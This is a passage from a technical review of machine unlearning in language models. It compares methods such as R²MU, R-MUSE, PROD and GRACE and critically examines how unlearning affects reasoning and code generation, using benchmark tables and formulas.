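R²MU reduced leaks to 1% of traces in the smaller model and to none in the larger, and reasoning scores returned almost to their original level. The recovery came from the LIMO term. Without it, the smaller model scored 0% on all three reasoning tests and the larger one averaged 17%.

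The table shows these results and those of a second experiment, which aimed to make the models respond more safely to harmful requests. The forget data in that experiment came from STAR-1, a set of about a thousand safety-related prompts with reasoning traces. Each cell gives the percentage score before and after unlearning, and the reasoning average covers AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Method | Forget data | Reasoning average | MATH-500 | MMLU |
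|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | RMU | WMDP | 52.7 → 49.5 | 86.0 → 86.4 | 53.0 → 46.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | RMU | STAR-1 | 52.7 → 51.5 | 86.0 → 85.4 | 53.0 → 50.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | R²MU without LIMO | WMDP | 52.7 → 0.0 | 86.0 → 0.0 | 53.0 → 45.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | R²MU | WMDP | 52.7 → 52.6 | 86.0 → 84.2 | 53.0 → 46.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | R²MU | STAR-1 | 52.7 → 53.9 | 86.0 → 83.8 | 53.0 → 50.2 |
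| Qwen, 14 billion | NPO | WMDP | 65.7 → 0.0 | 93.8 → 0.0 | not reported |
| Qwen, 14 billion | RMU | WMDP | 65.7 → 48.9 | 93.8 → 72.9 | 73.4 → 68.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | RMU | STAR-1 | 65.7 → 47.0 | 93.8 → 72.2 | 73.4 → 68.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | R²MU without LIMO | WMDP | 65.7 → 16.9 | 93.8 → 26.2 | 73.4 → 68.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | R²MU | WMDP | 65.7 → 63.0 | 93.8 → 91.0 | 73.4 → 68.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | R²MU | STAR-1 | 65.7 → 64.8 | 93.8 → 93.0 | 73.4 → 68.6 |

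On WMDP, removing the LIMO term cut the smaller model's MATH-500 accuracy from 84% to zero but changed its MMLU score by less than one point. A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen almost no difference.

In the STAR-1 results, RMU again lowered the larger model's reasoning average by about a quarter and the smaller model's only slightly, so the difference between the two models was not specific to biology.

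LIMO consists of mathematics, as do two of the three reasoning tests, so the evidence for recovery in other subjects is limited. The larger model's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, did return to 48%, but Wang and colleagues didn't test planning or programming. MMLU scores hardly recovered. The results also depend on the balance between the two new terms. With $b$ at 0.25, the smaller model solved only 40% of MATH-500, and very large values of $a$ also caused a sharp drop.

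R²MU also breaks the model's reasoning on questions about the target. In the published examples, the reasoning traces are strings of fragments that repeat "wait" and "no". The judge's instructions group repetitive text with irrelevant text, so a collapsed trace counts as successful forgetting. *REDaCT* (2026) reports such a collapse on at least 95% of forget-set prompts, and the newer method *GUARD* (2026) is designed for more natural forgetting. Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, warn that suppressing traces too strongly can also produce gibberish on related prompts. Mathematics tests wouldn't detect that collateral damage.

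### A test with image-reading models

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, judged R²MU much less favourably. They tested models that read both images and text, using questions about 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, each with a picture and a written profile. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote step-by-step reasoning for the answers, a smaller Gemini model checked it, and human experts reviewed the result. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on all the data, then had them unlearn 5%, 10% or 15% of it.

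Their measure of lasting damage is Reasoning Capability Retention (RCR). A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning that the unlearned model writes for a question outside the forget set. It answers yes if the reasoning is coherent, rests only on the profile or image, and leads to the model's answer. The judge does this three times for each question, and the majority decides. If $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, then for $n$ questions

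$$\text{RCR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[v_{i1}+v_{i2}+v_{i3}\ge 2\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Taking the majority removes some of the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones.

Every method that changes the model's parameters lowered RCR on every part of the benchmark. These methods included gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and two methods designed for multimodal models. Li and colleagues describe the damage from R²MU as severe, and often saw models repeat "wait" or "thinking" without making progress. The damage barely showed in the multiple-choice scores. When Qwen unlearned 5% of the data with R²MU, its accuracy on retained questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.8%.

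RCR measures something narrower than the ability to solve hard problems. The reasoning in the published examples is only a sentence or two long, and a model can fail for using correct outside knowledge. The judge also applies much the same rules the researchers used to select the training data, so a low score might partly mean that the model has stopped writing in the style it learned during fine-tuning.

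### Why the verdicts on R²MU differ

The two studies tested R²MU under very different conditions.

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Text-only reasoning models, 8 and 14 billion parameters | Image-reading models, about 7 billion parameters |
| Target | Hazardous biology | Facts about people |
| Test of reasoning | Correct answers to mathematics and science problems | A judge's opinion of the written reasoning |
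| Accuracy on the target, before and after R²MU | 62% → 31% and 76% → 31% | 52% → 47% and 61% → 57% (5% of data forgotten) |
| Verdict on reasoning | Almost fully preserved | Severely damaged |

The LIMO term may account for much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues applied the trace-forgetting loss to the reasoning, the final answer and the component that passes image information to the language model. They don't mention a retain loss on worked reasoning, although they say they generally followed the original implementations. If they left that loss out, the collapse matches what Wang and colleagues saw without it. If they included it, worked mathematics in text may do little to preserve reasoning about photographs.

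R²MU also barely made the image-reading models forget. Like RMU, it needs careful tuning, and settings that work for one kind of model may not suit another. The second study is therefore weak evidence that R²MU inevitably ruins reasoning, but better evidence that developers can't assume the protection will carry over to a new kind of model.

### Steering around a reasoning subspace

Li and colleagues propose R-MUSE, which changes the model's activations while it answers and leaves its parameters alone. It uses two sets of directions in activation space. The first set captures the difference between the model's usual replies to forget-set questions and refusals to answer them, with separate averages for the reasoning and the final answer. R-MUSE steers the activations along the main direction in this set, $v$.

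The second set is the reasoning subspace. To find it, the researchers compare step-by-step solutions to retained questions with one-sentence answers to the same questions. They keep the directions that account for at least 80% of the variation in these differences. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto this subspace, R-MUSE steers along

$$v_{\text{safe}}=(I-P)\,v,$$

which removes the part of $v$ that lies inside the subspace. In two dimensions, if the reasoning subspace were the horizontal axis and $v$ were (3, 4), then $v_{\text{safe}}$ would be (0, 4).

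R-MUSE steers an answer only if $\|Ph\|/\|h\|$, the share of the length of the prompt's activation vector $h$ that lies in the reasoning subspace, is below 0.85. It then rotates the activation towards $v_{\text{safe}}$ by an angle that depends on how far the activation is from those of typical refusals.

The protection is incomplete even in theory. The rotation keeps the vector's length fixed, so turning it towards a direction outside the subspace shrinks the part inside. Li and colleagues prove that this part is multiplied by

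$$\frac{\sin\big((1-\lambda)\phi\big)}{\sin\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the activation and $v_{\text{safe}}$, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of that angle covered by the rotation. Halfway through a right angle, the factor is 0.71, so nearly 30% of the reasoning component is gone. The check that decides whether to steer therefore matters a great deal.

With 5% of the data to forget, R-MUSE lowered Qwen's accuracy on the forget set from 60.7% to 32.5% and kept its accuracy on retained questions at 54.0%. When the researchers removed the subspace, accuracy on retained questions dropped to 34.0% and RCR fell noticeably. This supports the approach, but removing the subspace also removed the check, so it's unclear which contributed more. The subspace may also contain more than reasoning, because step-by-step solutions differ from one-sentence answers in length and style too.

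R-MUSE didn't fully remove the target facts from the reasoning traces. Qwen's leakage score, which combines literal mentions of them with indirect ones, fell from 82.4% to 48.2%. The knowledge also stays in the parameters, so anyone who runs the model without the steering can get it back.

### Questions that need two steps

*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler kind of multi-step reasoning. Its benchmark, ReMem, has questions about 20 invented people, each shown in many images. A single-hop question names the person in the picture and asks for a fact, such as an address. A multi-hop question asks for the address of "the person in this image", so the model must recognise the person before recalling the fact.

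They fine-tuned LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the people, then used five methods to unlearn a fifth of the data. For the people the smaller model was meant to remember, accuracy after unlearning was 4.5 to 8 percentage points lower on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. With gradient difference, for example, accuracy was 69.6% on multi-hop questions and 74.6% on single-hop ones. In the larger model, the gap was at most about three points, and it disappeared with one method.

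Kwon and colleagues conclude that unlearning harms multi-step reasoning more than simple recall. Their figures don't establish this, because they give accuracy before unlearning only for both kinds of question together (91.5% for the smaller model). A multi-hop question is harder to begin with. If the two steps succeed independently, then

$$P(\text{multi-hop})\approx P(\text{recognise the person})\times P(\text{recall the fact}).$$

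The smaller model's multi-hop accuracy was 89% to 93% of its single-hop accuracy, depending on the method. If it already failed to recognise about one person in ten before unlearning, that alone would explain the gap. The gaps are also small. All the scores are multiples of 1/224, which suggests 224 questions of each kind, so a five-point gap is about eleven questions. All five methods started from the same fine-tuned model, so the fact that each produced a gap in the smaller model is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

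Accuracy fell on both kinds of question, and the drop was much larger than the difference between the two kinds. The smaller model scored 91.5% overall before unlearning, but afterward it scored between 50% and 75% on single-hop questions about people it was supposed to remember. It lost less than three points on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, whichever unlearning method was used. MMBench scores, like MMLU scores, therefore didn't reflect most of the damage.

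ReMem also casts doubt on two earlier benchmarks for image-reading models, because Kwon and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on them had never properly learned the facts. One was MLLMU-Bench, which Li and colleagues extended for their study. Before unlearning, their LLaVA model correctly answered only 26% of fill-in-the-blank questions about the forget set, so their forgetting scores may partly reflect facts the model never knew. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), another benchmark, combines multi-hop questions with tests of whether forgotten facts can be recovered.

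### Training strength and model size

Unlearning does more harm when the training steps are larger. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) had Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn scientific abstracts and program code at several learning rates, which set the size of each step. At the lowest rate, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 65.4% and on the retain set from 65.5% to 54.0%. Doubling the rate reduced them further, to 58.2% and 49.5%. The result of a single before-and-after comparison therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the method.

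Xu and colleagues also tracked Qwen-2.5-7B's scores on GSM8K and MATH, a larger set of competition problems, through up to 100 successive unlearning requests. The forget set in that experiment consisted of mathematics problems, so the unlearning was partly meant to lower these scores. The declines therefore aren't comparable with the losses in the table, where mathematics was not the target.

Repeated unlearning requests can make a model's performance drop suddenly. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 over ten rounds of unlearning. With gradient ascent, the model's MMLU score fell from 58% after the first round to 31% by the fifth. With gradient difference, MMLU stayed stable, but the score on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers out of ten, fell from 8.0 to 4.9 between the fourth and fifth rounds. Some MT-Bench questions require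 reasoning or mathematics, but the overall score doesn't separate them from the rest.

The loss of general ability depends on the method as well as the amount of training. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, lowered a Llama model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 5.2 when used to unlearn WMDP's biology content. RMU did better than LLMU on forgetting and retained ability combined, but both methods reduced general ability by more than 5% in most of the study's tests.

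The evidence on model size is mixed. The 13-billion LLaVA model kept more of its reasoning ability than the 7-billion version with most methods, but it also forgot less, so its better scores may only mean that the same training had a weaker effect on it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the larger model lost far more reasoning to RMU than the smaller one, though both had almost identical accuracy on the WMDP questions afterwards. But one model was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, so size may not be the reason. The largest model in either comparison has 14 billion parameters, and neither study gives a basis for predicting the loss in a much larger one.

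## How much code generation does unlearning cost?

Unlearning has removed anywhere from almost none to almost all of code models' ability to program. The loss often grows with the amount of code to be forgotten. It has been smallest when the method stopped early or gave the model something else to write.

### Why code is a demanding test

One wrong token can make a program fail, while most readers would overlook a slip that small in an essay. If a model writes `<` where a loop needs `<=`, the program may skip the last item in a list, and a missing bracket can stop it from running.

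Researchers therefore run the programs that a model writes. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the model solves on its first attempt. With $n$ tasks,

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the first program for task $i$ passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. A program that is nearly right gets no credit.

The $p^L$ formula for exact match gives a rough idea of how sensitive pass@1 is to small amounts of damage. Suppose a 100-token program works only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.999 succeeds 90% of the time. At 0.995 it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 0.99 only 37%. Real programming tasks are less strict, because most have many correct solutions and a variable can have almost any name. Even so, a small change in a model's token probabilities could greatly reduce its pass@1 score.

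### Forgetting hardware designs

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, and many of these designs belong to companies that don't want a model to reproduce them. In *When Forgetting Builds Reliability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how removing such designs affects a model's ability to write new ones. They fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 Verilog designs with written specifications, then had each model unlearn 100, 200 or 300 of them. The forgotten designs were ordinary examples that stood in for proprietary or faulty code.

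The table shows pass@1 on Verilog tasks held out from training. (The paper calls CodeLlama-7B "Llama-7B".)

| Model | Method | Before | 100 forgotten (10%) | 200 forgotten (20%) | 300 forgotten (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Gradient ascent | 49% | 40% | 26% | 3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Liang and colleagues | 49% | 47% | 45% | 44% |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 53% | 35% | 28% | 15% |
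| Llama-3-8B | Liang and colleagues | 53% | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Gradient ascent | 55% | 54% | 49% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Liang and colleagues | 55% | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Gradient ascent | 57% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Liang and colleagues | 57% | 56% | 53% | 55% |

SimNPO did no better than gradient ascent on CodeLlama-7B, leaving 40%, 20% and 1%. Larger forget sets also meant more training. Gradient ascent made six passes over the 100 designs and four over the 300, so CodeLlama-7B processed twice as many examples with the larger set.

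CodeLlama-7B's results also show that other measures can miss a large drop in working code. When the forget set grew from 100 to 200 designs, the share of programs that worked after gradient ascent (pass@1) fell from 40% to 26%. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference designs, stayed at 40.5, and its loss per token on held-out code rose only from 0.46 to 0.48.

### How the hardware method limits the damage

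Liang and colleagues made two changes to SimNPO. One is a mask that keeps Verilog's reserved words (such as `module`, `assign` and `wire`) and other marked stretches of syntax out of the forget loss. Training then no longer lowers the probability of words that every design needs.

The other change is a cutoff. The method computes SimNPO's loss for each design $i$ on the unmasked tokens. With $\gamma=0$, the value the researchers used, and an average loss per token of $L_i$, this is

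$$\phi_i=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{-\beta L_i}\right).$$

A design affects training only while $\phi_i$ is above 0.35. With the paper's setting of $\beta=2.5$, training on a design stops once $L_i$ reaches about 0.24. Before unlearning, the four models had losses between 0.25 and 0.41 on held-out Verilog. The comparison is approximate because of the mask, but it suggests that training on a memorised design stops when the design is nearly as hard to predict as an unfamiliar one. The design would be about as hard for a retrained model to predict.

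The researchers measured forgetting in two ways. One, MinK++, is based on the tokens in a text that the model rates least likely, since a text it has trained on tends to contain fewer unlikely tokens. A score near 0.5 is typical of a model that never trained on the text. The researchers ran every method until the score was close to 0.5, so that the comparison was fairer, with all the models having forgotten about equally by that measure.

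Their other measure, PrivLeak, estimates how likely the model is to reproduce pieces of the forgotten designs, and its results are less reassuring. When CodeLlama-7B unlearned 100 designs, its score fell from 0.98 to 0.75 with gradient ascent and to 0.70 with the new method. Taken at face value, these scores mean the model could still reproduce much of what it was supposed to forget.

It is also unclear which of the two changes gave the new method its advantage. The method usually needed only one pass over the forget set, so part of the advantage may come from training less. The researchers didn't compare it with gradient difference, which might have protected the model by training on other Verilog designs.

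They also had no retrained model for comparison, although training one would have taken little compute. Fine-tuning the original CodeLlama-7B on the remaining 700 designs would have shown how much of the five-point loss came from having fewer examples and how much was collateral damage from unlearning. Llama-3-8B's drop from 53% to 24% suggests that the protection has limits. Liang and colleagues suggest that this model was more fragile because, unlike the other three, it was not built specifically for code.

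### PROD

Jiang, Dong and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, designed a method called PROD that, unlike gradient ascent, specifies what the model should write instead of the forgotten code. At each position in the forgotten code, PROD starts with the original model's probabilities for the next token. It sets the probability of the forgotten token to zero, discards the least likely of the other tokens, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If $p_0$ is the original distribution and $S$ is the set of tokens that survive, the new target is

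$$p_T(w)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_0(w)}{\sum_{v\in S}p_0(v)} & \text{if } w\in S\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The best results came from choosing $S$ as the smallest set of tokens that covers 80% of the probability left after removing the forgotten one. Suppose the original model gives the forgotten token 0.90, two alternatives 0.06 and 0.03, and everything else 0.01 in total. The two alternatives hold 90% of the remaining probability, so they form $S$, with new probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Training then moves the model towards these fixed targets, and the gradient shrinks as the model approaches them.

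Unlike the hardware method, PROD does not exempt syntax. If the forgotten code contains a colon where Python allows nothing else, the target still gives that colon a probability of zero, so the model learns to break Python's syntax there. The hope is that the effect stays confined to the forgotten passage.

Jiang and colleagues tested PROD on three kinds of unwanted code:

- **Copyrighted code:** 100 files from a public collection. The model sees the first half of a file, and forgetting is better the less its continuation overlaps with the second half.
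- **Insecure code:** 1,916 snippets with 50 types of security flaw. The test combines overlap with the original snippet and the results of a program that scans for flaws.
- **Deprecated interfaces:** 3,449 snippets from 252 software packages. An interface, or API, is the set of functions that a package offers to other programs, and developers deprecate a function when they advise programmers to stop using it. The test checks whether the model still writes the old call.

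The researchers used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests, to measure how much programming ability the model kept. When CodeLlama-7B unlearned the copyrighted files, gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods all reached about 90% forgetting, but at peak forgetting the model solved almost none of the HumanEval problems. With PROD, the model forgot about as much but kept far more of its programming ability. PROD also ranked first on all three tasks by the Pareto Dominance Ratio, the researchers' own summary score.

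Some of the damaged models wrote nothing, some repeated line breaks or leftover training markers, and others wrote code with broken syntax. One HumanEval problem is to compute the average distance between a list of numbers and their mean. After gradient ascent, the model gave no solution. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, it began adding up distances from the first number instead of the mean, then stopped partway. The PROD model solved the problem.

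Jiang and colleagues also tried to recover the copyrighted code by giving the model longer and longer openings of it. The overlap between the model's output and the forgotten code stayed below 0.05 with PROD but exceeded 0.3 with the other methods. However, the researchers used only checkpoints that had kept at least 60% of their HumanEval score. The other methods tend to destroy the model as it forgets, so for them this rule probably selected early checkpoints, before the model had forgotten much.

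### Eight methods on outdated functions

None of the methods that Jiang and colleagues compared with PROD used a retain set. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, included two that do, and one of them beat PROD. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who wrote *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.)

Their targets were deprecated functions in eight Python libraries, such as PyTorch's `torch.norm`, now replaced by `torch.linalg.norm`. They took unfinished code from public projects and had each model complete it five times. They included an example in the benchmark only if the model used the outdated function at least once. Half the examples served as the forget set, and the other half tested whether forgetting carried over to new code.

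For the retain set, they reused the five completions. They found the function the model had used most often, excluding the deprecated one, and kept a completion containing it. For example, a model about to unlearn `torch.norm` might train on its own solution that used `torch.abs`.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). The column for outdated functions gives the share of completions in the forget set that still contain an outdated function. The last column gives the share of completions for code unrelated to the target that still use the same function as before unlearning. Both columns are averages over the three models.

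| Method | Outdated functions | HumanEval, Qwen | HumanEval, StarCoder2 | HumanEval, DeepSeek | Unrelated calls unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 30.7% | 51.8% | 31.7% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.0% | 42.7% | 29.3% | 56.7% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 3.8% | 51.2% | 31.1% | 57.9% | 86% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 8.9% | 50.6% | 28.7% | 58.5% | 76% |
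| Training on random answers | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 14.6% | 49% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 47.0% | 28.0% | 55.5% | 91% |
| NPO | 14.1% | 53.0% | 31.7% | 59.8% | 93% |
| SimNPO | 3.8% | 41.5% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 61% |
| PROD | 8.7% | 45.7% | 29.9% | 49.4% | 71% |

Gradient difference nearly eliminated the outdated functions, with a net change of one HumanEval problem in each model. NPO kept slightly more of the models' other abilities but left almost four times as many outdated functions. Training on random answers removed the outdated functions almost completely but ruined the models.

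Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with a retain set that reinforces other ways to continue the same code, and Liu and colleagues credit this combination for its success. Comparing it with gradient ascent alone supports this, because both methods use the same forget loss. Adding the retain set raised Qwen's HumanEval score from 42.7% to 51.2%. It also improved forgetting in StarCoder2 and DeepSeek, perhaps because a model with a good alternative is less likely to reproduce the old function.

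Only gradient difference and the KL version used the retain set, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient difference has the best forget loss. NPO with the same retain set might have done as well or better. The researchers also took most of their settings from earlier studies, and some of these may have favored certain methods. Still, gradient difference beat PROD on both forgetting and HumanEval in all three models, so PROD's advantage in the earlier study may depend on which methods it was compared with.

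Gradient ascent did much less harm here than in the PROD study, where it left CodeLlama-7B almost unable to program. A likely explanation is that the PROD study had the model unlearn whole files, while the new targets were short completions. The new study also trained small add-on modules (LoRA) instead of all the model's parameters, and it stopped after five passes over the data whether or not forgetting was complete.

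HumanEval can miss more local changes in the code a model writes. After gradient ascent, DeepSeek-Coder solved almost as many HumanEval problems as before, but it used the same function as before in only 57% of its completions of unrelated code. The other functions may also have been correct, but the researchers didn't run the completions to check.

They also tested AdaLoRA-L, a model-editing method that trains a model to write the recommended replacement function every time. Qwen then used the replacement in 88% of its completions, up from 20%, but its HumanEval score fell from 51.8% to 4.3%. Training a model on a specific replacement is therefore not enough to protect its coding ability. AdaLoRA-L trained the model to give a single answer in each context, while gradient difference reinforced many completions that the model already favoured.

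Functions that developers deprecated after a model's training data ended were harder to unlearn than those deprecated earlier. After gradient difference, StarCoder2 still used the newly deprecated functions 16% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the others. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12% and 1.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data presented the newly deprecated functions as good practice. The comparison is based on only three functions in one model and seven in the other.

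### When programming itself is the target

Developers might also want a model that can't program at all. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove Llama-3-8B's ability to program while keeping its ability to solve math problems. They chose math partly because earlier research had found that the two skills use overlapping parts of a model.

The forget set consisted of 1,009 solutions that the model itself wrote to problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The researchers searched for prompts that would elicit varied, working programs. The retain set was the training portion of GSM8K.

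Their method trains a LoRA module on the forget set. The module records how the parameters would change if the model got better at such programs, and subtracting a multiple of that change should make the model worse at them. A second module, trained on GSM8K, is then added to repair the mathematics. For the programming experiment, the full calculation was

$$\theta=\theta_0-4\,\Delta_{\text{code}}+\Delta_{\text{maths}}-0.4\,\Delta'_{\text{code}},$$

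where $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters and $\Delta'_{\text{code}}$ comes from a new round of training on the forget set. The table follows the model through these steps.

| Step | MBPP pass@1 (to forget) | GSM8K (to keep) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 74.4% |
| Subtract the code module | 5.3% | 59.6% |
| Add the mathematics module | 10.6% | 68.2% |
| Subtract the new code module | 0.3% | 65.1% |

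The model lost practically all of its ability to solve MBPP problems and about nine points on GSM8K. The first subtraction is the most informative step because the model had not yet trained on any mathematics. It lowered the GSM8K score by nearly 15 points, so removing one skill clearly damaged the other. This may mean that programming and arithmetic share parts of the model, as the researchers expected. But subtracting four times the learned change is drastic and could also have harmed many unrelated skills, and they tested no others in this experiment.

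Adding the mathematics module restored some programming ability as well as arithmetic, raising the MBPP score from 5.3% to 10.6%. This is further evidence that the two abilities are linked, although the module could have had the same effect by repairing the model's writing in general.

In the main comparison, RMU cut the model's MBPP score from 69.3% to 20.6% and left its GSM8K score unchanged at about 75%, so the model lost much of its programming ability with no measurable loss in mathematics. Two other methods nearly eliminated its programming ability but lowered its GSM8K score to 55% and 65%.

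GSM8K is also a lenient test here, because the model trained on problems from the same collection. When Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, which is weaker at mathematics, its GSM8K score rose from 38% to 44% as its MBPP score fell to zero, evidently because the extra training had taught it something new. Mathematical problems from another source would have shown more clearly what the model had kept.

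### Forgetting whole collections of code

Researchers can also use unlearning to find out what training data contributes to a model. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B unlearn 48 collections of text, one at a time, and compared its scores on 31 benchmarks before and after. The collections included books, Wikipedia, code from GitHub, individual programming languages, and solutions that use particular algorithms, such as sorting or searching a tree.

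Their method, GRACE, applies gradient ascent to the target collection and monitors the model's loss on other text. If that loss rises above its original level, GRACE switches to ordinary training on the other text until the loss recovers, then resumes gradient ascent.

Forgetting GitHub affected much more than programming. It caused larger-than-average losses in 14 kinds of ability, as did forgetting scripts written in Shell, a language for controlling computers. Code and algorithms were among the collections that most affected mathematical reasoning and drawing inferences from text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that code teaches a model to handle symbols and logical relations in general.

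Forgetting algorithms generally harmed code generation more than forgetting any single programming language did. The researchers conclude that the model understands algorithms independently of the language they appear in. But the algorithm collections came from programming exercises, which resemble the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, so a simpler possibility is that forgetting them affected scores on those tests more directly.

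If programming and mathematics draw on the same underlying skill, they should tend to decline together as the model forgets different collections. The evidence is mixed. Across the 48 experiments, losses in code generation correlated at 0.37 with losses in advanced mathematics, but at only 0.15 with losses in basic mathematics, which could easily be chance. The correlation with losses in handling long texts was stronger, at 0.57.

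All these conclusions assume that GRACE removes only the effect of the target collection, leaving a model equivalent to one retrained without it. To check this, Zhao and colleagues unlearned Wikipedia's mathematics articles and measured the model's perplexity on other subjects. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss per token, so lower is better.

| Wikipedia articles | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
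|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (target) | 5.60 | 28.14 |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 |
| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 |

The researchers take the pattern as a sign of precision, since the model's performance fell most on the subjects closest to mathematics. Yet perplexity on physics almost doubled. A model that had never read Wikipedia's mathematics articles would still have learned physics from Wikipedia's physics articles and many other sources, so it is hard to believe it would do that badly. The model even got more than 10% worse on history and psychology, which the researchers describe as unaffected.

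GRACE's stopping rule probably adds to the damage. GRACE continues until the model predicts the target articles no better than a copy of them cut into short pieces and shuffled. A model trained without the articles would still predict them better than the shuffled copy, because it would have learned English grammar and something about the same topics from other text. GRACE therefore seems to remove more than retraining without the articles would.

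If unlearning GitHub damages unrelated abilities in the same way, some of the loss in reasoning comes from the unlearning method rather than the absence of code. The experiment is then better evidence of how unlearning a large body of code would affect a model's reasoning than of what the model learned from that code.

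## Why might multi-step abilities fail first, and are they erased or suppressed?

Unlearning can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on multi-step problems while barely affecting its accuracy on simple questions. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and program code in six successive requests. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer choices each, fell from 73.1% to 69.1%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems, fell from 39.6% to 5.8%.

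Multi-step abilities might fail first for any of four reasons, all still hypotheses. Small errors may compound over many steps, the model's general loss may rise past a threshold, a few important attention heads may be damaged, or the model may stop giving answers in a usable form. In many cases the ability is suppressed rather than erased, since brief retraining brings it back.

The table shows some of Xu and colleagues' results for Yi-6B. Perplexity is measured on text the model was meant to keep, and the last column gives the GSM8K score after brief retraining on the forget set.

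| Method | Learning rate | Requests | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Perplexity | GSM8K after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 73.1% | 39.6% | 7.8 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 69.5% | 12.3% | too large to measure | 39.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 19.6% | 0.0% | too large to measure | 39.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 69.1% | 5.8% | too large to measure | 18.4% |
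| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 19.3% | 0.0% | too large to measure | 0.0% |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 72.9% | 37.5% | 1,111 | 39.7% |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 71.7% | 24.7% | 10.7 | 2.0% |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 62.2% | 1.0% | 598 | 0.6% |

### Small errors that compound

If unlearning lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 0.99 to 0.97, its success rate falls by two percentage points on a one-step task, but from $0.99^{50}\approx 61\%$ to $0.97^{50}\approx 22\%$ on a 50-step task. This is the $p^L$ argument again, with steps in place of tokens.

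The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that a single wrong step ruins the answer. A large reasoning model may break the last assumption by noticing a mistake and fixing it. If it repairs a share $c$ of its errors, the effective success rate per step is

$$p_{\text{eff}}=1-(1-p)(1-c).$$

With $c=0.8$, the same damage lowers success over 50 steps from 90% to 74%, a much smaller drop. But unlearning could also damage the ability to correct mistakes, and if $c$ falls to 0.4 as well, success drops to 40%. A model that relies on self-correction could therefore withstand unlearning better than the simple formula predicts, or lose more percentage points than a model that never corrects itself.

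A good test would use versions of one task that differ only in length, such as adding up 5, 10 or 20 numbers. If errors compound, the logarithm of accuracy should fall linearly with the number of steps, and unlearning should make the decline steeper.

The Yi-6B results only partly fit this explanation. After six unlearning requests with gradient ascent, the model kept 92% of its margin over guessing on CommonsenseQA but only 15% of its GSM8K score. If accuracy fell as much on each step of a GSM8K problem as it did on CommonsenseQA, a typical problem would need about 25 steps to produce that loss, but GSM8K problems take between two and eight. Either accuracy fell more on the individual steps than on the CommonsenseQA questions, or something else also went wrong. GSM8K also requires the model to write out a solution, so the tests differ in more than length.

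### A loss threshold

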